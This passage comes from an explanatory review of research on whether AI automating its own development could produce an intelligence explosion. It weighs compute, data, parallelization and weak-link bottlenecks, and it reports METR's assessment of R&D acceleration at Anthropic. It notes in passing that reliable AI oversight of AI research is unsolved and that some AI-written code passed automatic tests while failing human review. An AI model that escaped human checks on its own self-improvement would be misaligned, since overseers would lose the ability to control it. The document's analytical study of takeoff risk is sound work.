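The third phase is exponential only if each round keeps improving AI by the same proportion. If ideas get harder to find and rounds can't get any shorter, the gains may shrink and growth may slow long before AI reaches a ceiling. Ord told Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that the possibility is credible enough to prepare for.

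### How the choice of measure matters

Some apparent explosions come from the way people measure ability. Suppose an AI's success rate on a set of tasks rises from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%, and finally to 100%. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and then becomes infinite. A graph of tasks per failure would show a singularity, even though the success rate rises by less each time and the AI has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

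Ord warns that METR's time horizon could behave in a similar way. A model with an infinite horizon could do tasks of any length of the kind METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or be slow to learn from new experience. An AI with unlimited computing efficiency might also be weak at work whose results nobody can reliably score.

A logarithmic scale, such as chess ratings, can hide an acceleration but not a singularity, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. A scale with a maximum, such as a percentage score, can hide a singularity.

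### A hard take-off without a singularity

Take-off could be dangerously fast even if no measure of AI grows without limit. Davidson and Houlden's simulation includes a ceiling on software, so nothing in it becomes infinite. They still estimate about a 40% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit at least three years of AI progress into four months.

A model can also describe the years before a predicted singularity without being right about the singularity itself. The 1960 model of world population that Thorstad cites predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population was still finite when Li and colleagues discussed the model a month before that date, but the curve had fit two thousand years of population data.

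A hard take-off doesn't require progress to accelerate for long. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and it then stays at that speed. If people alone would need five years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, research at this speed would take six months.

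## Can AI research accelerate without more computing power and data?

A company with a million AI researchers might still progress slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. For example, a laboratory with enough chips to run 100 two-week experiments at a time can run 2,600 a year. If researchers shared these equally, a thousand humans would get two or three each per year, while a million AI researchers would get one each about every 385 years.

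The AI researchers could use the time to think and choose the 2,600 ideas most worth testing. How much this would help depends on how far thought can replace experiments. AI companies evidently value experiments highly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training runs of its models.

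The stock of chips would keep growing while AI research accelerated, but perhaps too slowly to matter. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If AI made a year's worth of progress in five weeks, capacity would grow by only about 12% in that time.

### When extra labour stops helping

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Here it is the percentage by which a company would raise its ratio of compute to labour if labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute. A common formula combines research compute *K* and labour *L* into a single quantity of research effort, *F*. With equal weights on the two inputs and an elasticity of σ, it is:

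F = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(*KL*). In the table, *K* and *L* both start at 1, then labour increases while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

The elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort that no amount of extra labour can raise.

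Even if a fixed supply of computing power limits how fast software can improve, that limit can still be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of about 0.83 and finds that unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year of progress would take 12 days. But labour would have to grow enormously to get near that limit. If 20 million AI researchers joined a staff of 2,000 people, labour would grow about 10,000-fold but research effort would grow only 15-fold.

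### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added this formula to Jones's equation. If the elasticity is above 1, full automation leads to lasting acceleration when λ exceeds β, as before. If the elasticity is exactly 1, λ must first be multiplied by labour's share of research effort. This adjustment cut Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* to a third. If the elasticity is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

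To estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, they looked at how AI companies responded to falling chip prices. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and compute. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should buy much more compute per employee as it gets cheaper relative to wages. The companies did so, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

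Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn what works as the largest models grow. They estimated how many near-frontier experiments each company could run by dividing its research compute by its training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

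The result reverses because raw compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of each computer operation halves while the largest training runs grow tenfold, an experiment on that scale costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute throughout. Buyers who spend a larger share on something are probably using it to replace other things if its price is falling, but probably can't do without it if its price is rising.

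There is some reason to prefer the frontier-experiments version. Accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But that version depends more on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research to training compute, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied it to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, though the two sources may count different things as research. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside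 the companies knows whether it did.

Cunningham and colleagues call the study's findings inconclusive, which seems right. Chan and colleagues conclude from it only that a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model of the loop, leaves bottlenecks in both training and experimental compute to future research.

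The history of AI research gives weak evidence for both answers. Davidson notes that growing computing budgets haven't let researchers run more near-frontier experiments, because the frontier has grown too. Software improved rapidly anyway, so rapid progress may not require more of these experiments. But each increase in scale also let researchers look for methods that nobody could have tried before. Those discoveries may have been easy ones, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would get no more of them.

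### Progress that depends on scale

Compute may also limit how much a good idea is worth. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible by training small models with and without the main ones. Together, these made training less than ten times as efficient. Even with published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, the total gain was less than 100 times.

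Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they compared models of different sizes. The transformer replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If this trend continues up to the scale of 2023's models, the switch to early transformers made training 352 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data made it another 3.7 times as efficient. In total, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or nearly 12 doublings, about ten of which came from these two changes.

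Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains larger and larger transformers by the same method. The developer's efficiency rises by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a standard transformer. This supports the view of Chan and colleagues that rapid growth in compute has inflated the estimates of *r*.

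Even people who expect an intelligence explosion take the limit on computing power seriously. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve *r*, lowering Davidson and Houlden's central estimate from 1.2 to 0.6, well below the threshold for acceleration.

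But the evidence for scale dependence comes from very small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 computer operations, and fewer than 10^17 for LSTMs, to draw conclusions about runs of up to 10^23. It adds that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

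Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency, including gains from post-training, grows about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. Ho and Whitfill assumed threefold growth in their calculation for OpenAI. Using tenfold instead would raise their *r* from 0.96 to about 2, but cutting that to a third to account for fixed compute would lower it to about 0.7. The adjustment for compute therefore has a larger effect than the correction to the growth rate.

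Past inventions may also have depended on scale because developers expected more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers looked for methods suited to the computers they would soon have. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods that don't need more, but it is unknown whether many exist.

### Could better research make up for fewer chips?

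Researchers might be able to test ideas on small models and predict what would happen on large ones. Chan and colleagues say that extrapolation from very small scales is already possible, and cite two well-known studies of how performance improves with scale. But the earlier study, from 2020, extrapolated wrongly and led developers to put too much of their extra compute into larger models and too little into more data. The later study, from 2022, recommended increasing both equally. Gundlach and colleagues credit this rule with a 3.7-fold gain. They report that the 2020 result was wrong partly because the models were small, but also because of avoidable mistakes, such as leaving out some of the models' parameters. More careful researchers, human or artificial, could presumably learn more from small experiments.

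It is less clear that they could keep getting more from the same compute. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how much researchers learn from smaller runs. If runs a thousandth of the full size are good enough, a company can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. But a fixed factor doesn't change whether progress keeps accelerating. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as many useful experiments would raise the ceiling in the table from 2 to 20, but effort would still stop growing there. To avoid a ceiling, AI would have to learn more and more from each unit of compute as it improved.

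AI could also choose its experiments better. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. A laboratory that skipped nine out of ten failures could make much faster progress with the same chips. However, once nearly every experiment was worth running, further improvements in selection would speed up research very little.

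Finally, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson argue that such improvements could keep speeding up experiments as well as training runs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Compute would then be no more of a bottleneck than before, even with an elasticity below 1.

Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments version rules this out by assumption. Better algorithms improve both the company's experiments and its best model, so an experiment near the new frontier takes as many chips as one near the old frontier did. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can keep learning what they need from models that have fallen behind the frontier.

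Code that makes better use of the chips avoids this problem, because it speeds up runs of every size. But such code can improve only so far. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50% efficiency, which can at most become twice as fast. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, reduced the training time of language models by 1%. An improvement of that size wouldn't sustain an explosion unless AI could find many more like it.

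### Which experiments would settle the question?

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of old data would reveal little more. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They admit that a full version of this test needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

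Gundlach and colleagues have since run scaling tests, but only on small models. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies to run the randomised experiment. Because it would be expensive, they suggest using AI systems instead of human researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

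The survey probably wouldn't settle much. In the formula above, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish the two. With a hundred times the labour, research effort would increase twofold at the lower elasticity and thirtyfold at the higher one. A company could measure the elasticity by giving the same chips to 10, 100 and 1,000 AI researchers working on comparable problems. If progress levelled off early, experiments would be a serious bottleneck. If it kept rising steeply, more thinking would be substituting for experiments, at least for problems of that size.

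Yearly records of how companies divide their chips between experiments and final training runs would also let Whitfill and Wu replace their assumed ratio with real data. Companies could also measure the gains from new algorithms at several scales, including the largest. If researchers kept finding improvements that worked well at a constant scale, Gundlach and colleagues' results would be much weaker evidence against a software intelligence explosion.

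### The supply of good data

Ho and Whitfill also wanted to know how much software progress comes from better training data. If most of it does, an explosion would look less likely. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of methods and data and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while the newer training methods reduced it only 3.7-fold.

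The balance may differ for the largest models, which can learn from poor data without running out of capacity. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements in method were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models can't show. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they found much less progress at small scale than the usual estimate of threefold a year. The newest data and methods together gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year.

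Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with suggesting that automated researchers might be good at this kind of work. Much of the improvement came from filtering web pages, and AI could test thousands of filters by training small models on the filtered text. But filtering can only select from text that already exists. According to Chan and colleagues, internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress.

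Forethought replies that a software explosion wouldn't need more data, because software progress means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data. Experiments can also reuse the same data. This is a good answer to worries about the quantity of data, but worries about its quality are harder to answer. Developers now get much of their best data by paying experts to demonstrate their work, and an AI that is already better than the experts has less to learn from them.

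Synthetic data, which AI produces, could replace data produced by people. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. So a model can learn quickly from a better one, but the most capable model in the world has no better one to imitate.

Automatic checking avoids this problem in some fields. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems, and a program can keep only the correct solutions for training. Because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, the selected solutions can be better than the model's usual work. AI research suits this method fairly well, since a computer can measure whether a change to a training program improved the result. But generating and checking data takes compute, so a shortage of data increases demand for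 chips that may already be scarce.

New methods would also be harder for AI to learn. Today's models understand transformers partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and AI will have to produce its own. Forethought expects this and the shortage of expert demonstrations to slow an explosion, but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. It argues that each round of improvement would face about the same handicap, so later rounds would still be shorter than earlier ones.

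With Chan and colleagues' values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If data problems multiplied the time for every doubling by 1.5, that ratio would stay the same, and progress would still accelerate from a slower start. But if the multiplier grew by about a third with each doubling, the doublings would stop getting shorter. Forethought's argument is reasonable, but its conclusion depends on how the multiplier changes, which nobody has measured.

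### Waiting for the real world

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, is more sceptical. He argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI research requires many skills that people learn only through experience, such as judging which projects are promising or running enormous computing clusters. Companies could record employees at work to capture these skills, but Reed expects the first attempts to fail and the delays to lengthen a take-off by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, says there are already too few human experts for this work.

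Forethought argues that AI could first invent a way to learn as efficiently as people do. Learning methods often transfer well between subjects. The program AlphaZero learned both chess and Go with the same method, and transformers, which were designed for text, also work for images and sound. An efficient learner would need far fewer examples to learn each new job. If 1,000 people in a profession recorded their work for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience to study.

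AI can learn skills people already have from recordings, but recordings can't supply results that nobody has yet. If a treatment takes a year to show its effects, a million AI researchers would have to wait a year for the first result. They could design better trials and run more of them at once, but each trial would need patients and laboratories. Chan and colleagues expect biology and similar fields to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback than AI research does.

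Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a rapid acceleration more likely in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the work than across all abilities at once. An AI could become far better than people at designing AI without yet being a superintelligence, because its knowledge of medicine or management had advanced much more slowly. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion, but Reed thinks the lack of experience in such fields would slow the explosion itself.

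## What if some research tasks cannot be automated or done in parallel?

Thorstad's bottleneck example, in which making nine-tenths of a process instantaneous speeds up the whole only tenfold, also applies to research. AI might write code and run experiments instantly while people still took time to decide what to try. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. When a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes this many times as fast:

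1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With *p* = 0.9, making the automated part ten times as fast speeds up the whole job 5.3-fold.

Tasks that cannot be automated or done in parallel limit how fast research can go, but the limit can be high. If people had to do only 1% of the work, research could go up to 100 times as fast, and at that speed ten years of progress would take about five weeks.

### Working around the slowest task

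Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. With unlimited free coding, researchers might change the mix, for example by building twenty versions of a program instead of thinking hard about which one to build. The elasticity of substitution, which the previous section applied to chips and labour, can also describe how well one research task makes up for another. If the elasticity is zero, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If it is between zero and 1, plentiful work on one task partly makes up for a shortage of another, but every task remains essential, and economists call such tasks weak links.

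The table shows how much research output rises if AI does 90% of the tasks at unlimited speed.

| Elasticity between tasks | If people stay spread across all tasks | If people move to the remaining 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.61 | 37-fold | 370-fold |

Moving people multiplies output by ten in every row, because each remaining task gets ten times as many workers. The rest of the gain comes from abundant automated work partly replacing scarce human work. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, derives the formula for the last column in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and the elasticity is σ, the limit is:

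1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Research approaches this limit only with an enormous amount of AI labour. At an elasticity of 0.61, AI labour equal to 100 times the human staff would raise output 68-fold, and 10,000 times the staff would raise it about 315-fold.

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between AI research tasks. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from *GATE*, which relies on data about how machines and workers substitute for each other in the wider economy. Whether the limit is tenfold or 370-fold therefore depends on an estimate from outside AI research.

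Weak links also mean that improving AI at the same tasks helps less and less. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that a small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of the research budget. If a laboratory spends 30% of its budget on machines, making them 1% more productive speeds up research by about 0.3%. As the machines improve, the laboratory does best to spend a growing share on people, whose work now limits its progress, so the next 1% improvement in machines speeds up research by less. Large gains then require machines that can take over new tasks.

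### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones, who published the 1995 equation, and Christopher Tonetti think that weak links will restrain explosive growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they estimate that since 1950 machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if businesses had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even though machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did.

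These figures rest on weak data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate when each task on a long list was automated, and they call this a heroic measurement. They also assume an elasticity of 0.3, and the share of lost growth falls to 57% if it is 0.1 instead.

They then estimate how much unlimited productivity at some tasks would raise output today. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and doing all of its work infinitely well would raise output by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. In both calculations, as in the middle column of the table, the people whose work AI takes over do not move to other jobs, so the long-run gains could be larger.

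In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines help to produce ideas, which in turn improve machines. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, even if machines eventually take over every task. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve, which they set at 0.5% a year.

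In this model, weak links delay an explosion, but only permanent ones prevent it. The delay is long because the simulation covers the whole economy and, even in the fast version, machines improve only 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. By comparison, the efficiency of AI software has been growing severalfold a year. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) bases a simple simulation on trends in AI progress. In that simulation, full automation of software research, with just 5% automation in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The two papers disagree more about how fast automation will spread than about weak links.

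### Why AI needs both new skills and more workers

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, applies the weak-link argument to AI research with a fixed number of people and chips. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Jones's equation combines these two kinds of progress. Tadepalli uses the distinction to answer the objection that no number of mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one.

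If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more of the work it can already do, but the remaining human tasks keep research below a fixed limit, such as the 370-fold limit in the table. If only capability improves, the laboratory runs short of AI workers. Suppose it employs 1,000 people and has enough chips for AI to do the work of another 9,000. Even if AI learns to do every task, the laboratory has the equivalent of only 10,000 researchers, because the same chips are spread over more tasks. Research speeds up once, then slows down as ideas get harder to find.

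Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a version of *r*, the returns to research effort, for each:

- **Efficiency returns** are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.
- **Capability returns** are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

An explosion requires both numbers to be above 1, but not full automation. In the model, people always do some of the work, though their share can shrink fast enough that it never stops the acceleration.

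### From time horizons to the human share of research

Capability is hard to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli estimates how fast capability grows from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He then calculates how much working time the longer tasks take up, using METR's timings of skilled professionals on 96 tasks.

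On these data, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. If people did 10% of the work, one doubling would leave them with 4% and a second with 1.6%. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, but some of that growth came from larger training runs, which a software explosion couldn't rely on. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. If software kept improving at the same pace, it alone would shrink the human share of the work by about 69% a year.

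For efficiency, he combines four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling, which together imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency has grown only slightly faster than research effort.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

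| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

In another 37% of the simulations, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and much of that evidence is poor.

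Efficiency is the kind of progress more likely to fall short, with the lower returns in 80% of the model's simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning everything else in the model. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The result also depends on whether research effort includes compute for experiments. If it does, effort has grown faster and efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8.

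The capability estimate looks safer, but it relies on very few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Using Tadepalli's lowest estimate of how much work each doubling automates would reduce capability returns to about 1.4, as would assuming that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. That is still above 1, but making both changes would reduce the figure to about 0.5.

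A more serious weakness is the assumption that longer tasks are always harder for AI. METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring. An hour spent deciding which of two projects to abandon may be harder for AI than a week of well-specified programming. If people must still do some short tasks however long AI's time horizon becomes, the human share of the work stops shrinking and eventually limits how much AI can speed up research.

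### Dividing research among millions of AIs

Even if AI could do every task, a larger workforce might not speed up research much. A factory with twice as many workers and machines can make twice as many robots, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the standard models of an intelligence explosion underestimate this problem.

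Jones's equation allows for duplicated effort through λ, but it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. This implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell finds implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, often several times over.

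AI research has similar delays. Many of the computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so extra chips let a company do more runs at once without making each run shorter. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. AIs may find this much easier than people do, but copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

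Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers work productively at the same time. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. The tools available at any moment limit how many researchers a project can use, and researchers beyond that limit add nothing. An explosion depends on how quickly the limit rises.

In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which raises the growth rate of efficiency by 15%. Better coordination might let the company use only some of the new workers.

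| Usable workforce grows, per doubling of efficiency, by | Growth rate of efficiency then |
|---|---|
| 100% | rises by 15% |
| 80% | rises by 8% |
| 59% | stays the same |
| 40% | falls by 7% |

At 80%, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. At 59%, automation may have made progress much faster than before, but it doesn't make progress accelerate any further.

Past estimates of *r* can't show which row is right. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers rather than ways to coordinate them, so history offers little evidence about a workforce that suddenly grows a thousandfold. An *r* below 1 would still rule out a software explosion in his model, but an *r* above 1 would no longer be enough to expect one.

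Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Coordination limits the benefit of having more AI researchers, but AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate work. No one has done this yet, so the limit could be anywhere from thousands of agents to many millions.

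### Picking the low apples

Current AI agents already make some research discoveries by themselves, but this has not made them equivalent to extra human researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to robots in an orchard. The robots pick quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. If *h* is the share of apples within their reach, *P* is the picking effort of people and *R* is that of robots, the share left on the tree is:

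h·e^(−P−R) + (1 − h)·e^(−P)

If the robots can reach 60% of the apples, they soon clear the lower branches, but no amount of robot effort will pick the other 40%. People have to pick those, and each hour they remove the same fraction of the remaining apples as they did before.

Each new generation of AI would therefore bring a burst of progress that fades, whereas in most other models better AI speeds up research permanently. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the agent twice does not double the improvement, because the first run finds most of the improvements the agent is capable of finding.

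The bursts could still add up to an intelligence explosion. If doubling agents' time horizon lets them find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon, progress accelerates without human help. Whether this happens depends on how many more improvements slightly better agents could find, which nobody knows.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives some idea of what AI agents can achieve. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and between May 2024 and early 2026 they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, reduced the time by 21%, and developers now use it for models with as many as a trillion parameters. Two contributions by AI systems saved about 1% each, by replacing slow code with faster library functions and by merging two operations on the chip.

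A larger attempt in May 2026 had a similar result. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. After about 10,000 runs, the better agent had cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

These results fit the apple-picking model, but they are weak evidence of a lasting limit. People had already spent two years making the easy improvements, and many of the human records also came from simple changes. One contestant made training 8% faster just by upgrading a software library. The agents also used models that developers have since replaced with stronger ones, which may find harder improvements.

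### Which tasks might stay human?

Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate. The main candidates are judging which ideas are promising, choosing goals and checking results.

The evidence on research judgement is mixed. AI can sometimes pick out promising ideas better than experts, but models failed to design useful evaluations for METR. Chan and colleagues also report that one automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. Models seem better at choosing between options they are given than at finding a question worth asking. But even the newest models fail at some well-defined work. GPT-6 couldn't solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which take experienced people hours or days.

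Choosing goals could become a bottleneck even though it takes little time now. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. If a research director spends an hour a week choosing between projects and the rest of the research becomes 100 times as fast, keeping up would take 100 hours a week. The director could delegate most of these choices to AI, but only if AI has good enough judgement.

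Checking AI's work could hold up research in the same way. METR's research *Notes* describe a March 2026 test in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed automatic tests. If people have to review every change, their reading speed limits how fast research can go. A company could remove this limit by having AI do the checking, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

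Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of research AI does alone grew from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Even doing that 26% instantly would make research only 1.4 times as fast if tasks are needed in fixed proportions, or 2.2 times as fast if they can partly substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.61). Most of the possible speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks, about which there is the least evidence.

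## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic, where the evidence is best. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company in 2026 and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers were using AI. But Anthropic didn't let METR publish most of the evidence.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

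METR worked on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models, records of staff numbers and training compute, and data on how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

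METR had reasons to expect a smaller change. New ideas get harder to find and progress has depended on growing compute, so a much faster pace would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. After seeing the data, most METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed about how to read the evidence, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that many people shortened their forecasts after reading METR's findings.

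The main measurement in the public version uses Anthropic's variant of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might block further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, of compute for training or experiments, or of algorithmic improvements left to find. It saw no evidence of a significant one. This counts against the view that compute or data is about to halt the loop, but METR isn't confident in the finding because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. The analysis behind the finding is among the material that Anthropic removed.

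METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to cut anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made cuts and how much the conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

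McCandlish's reason is plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement about data that researchers at METR and Anthropic find hard to interpret. Outsiders can examine the index more closely than the other parts.

### How test scores become a rate of progress

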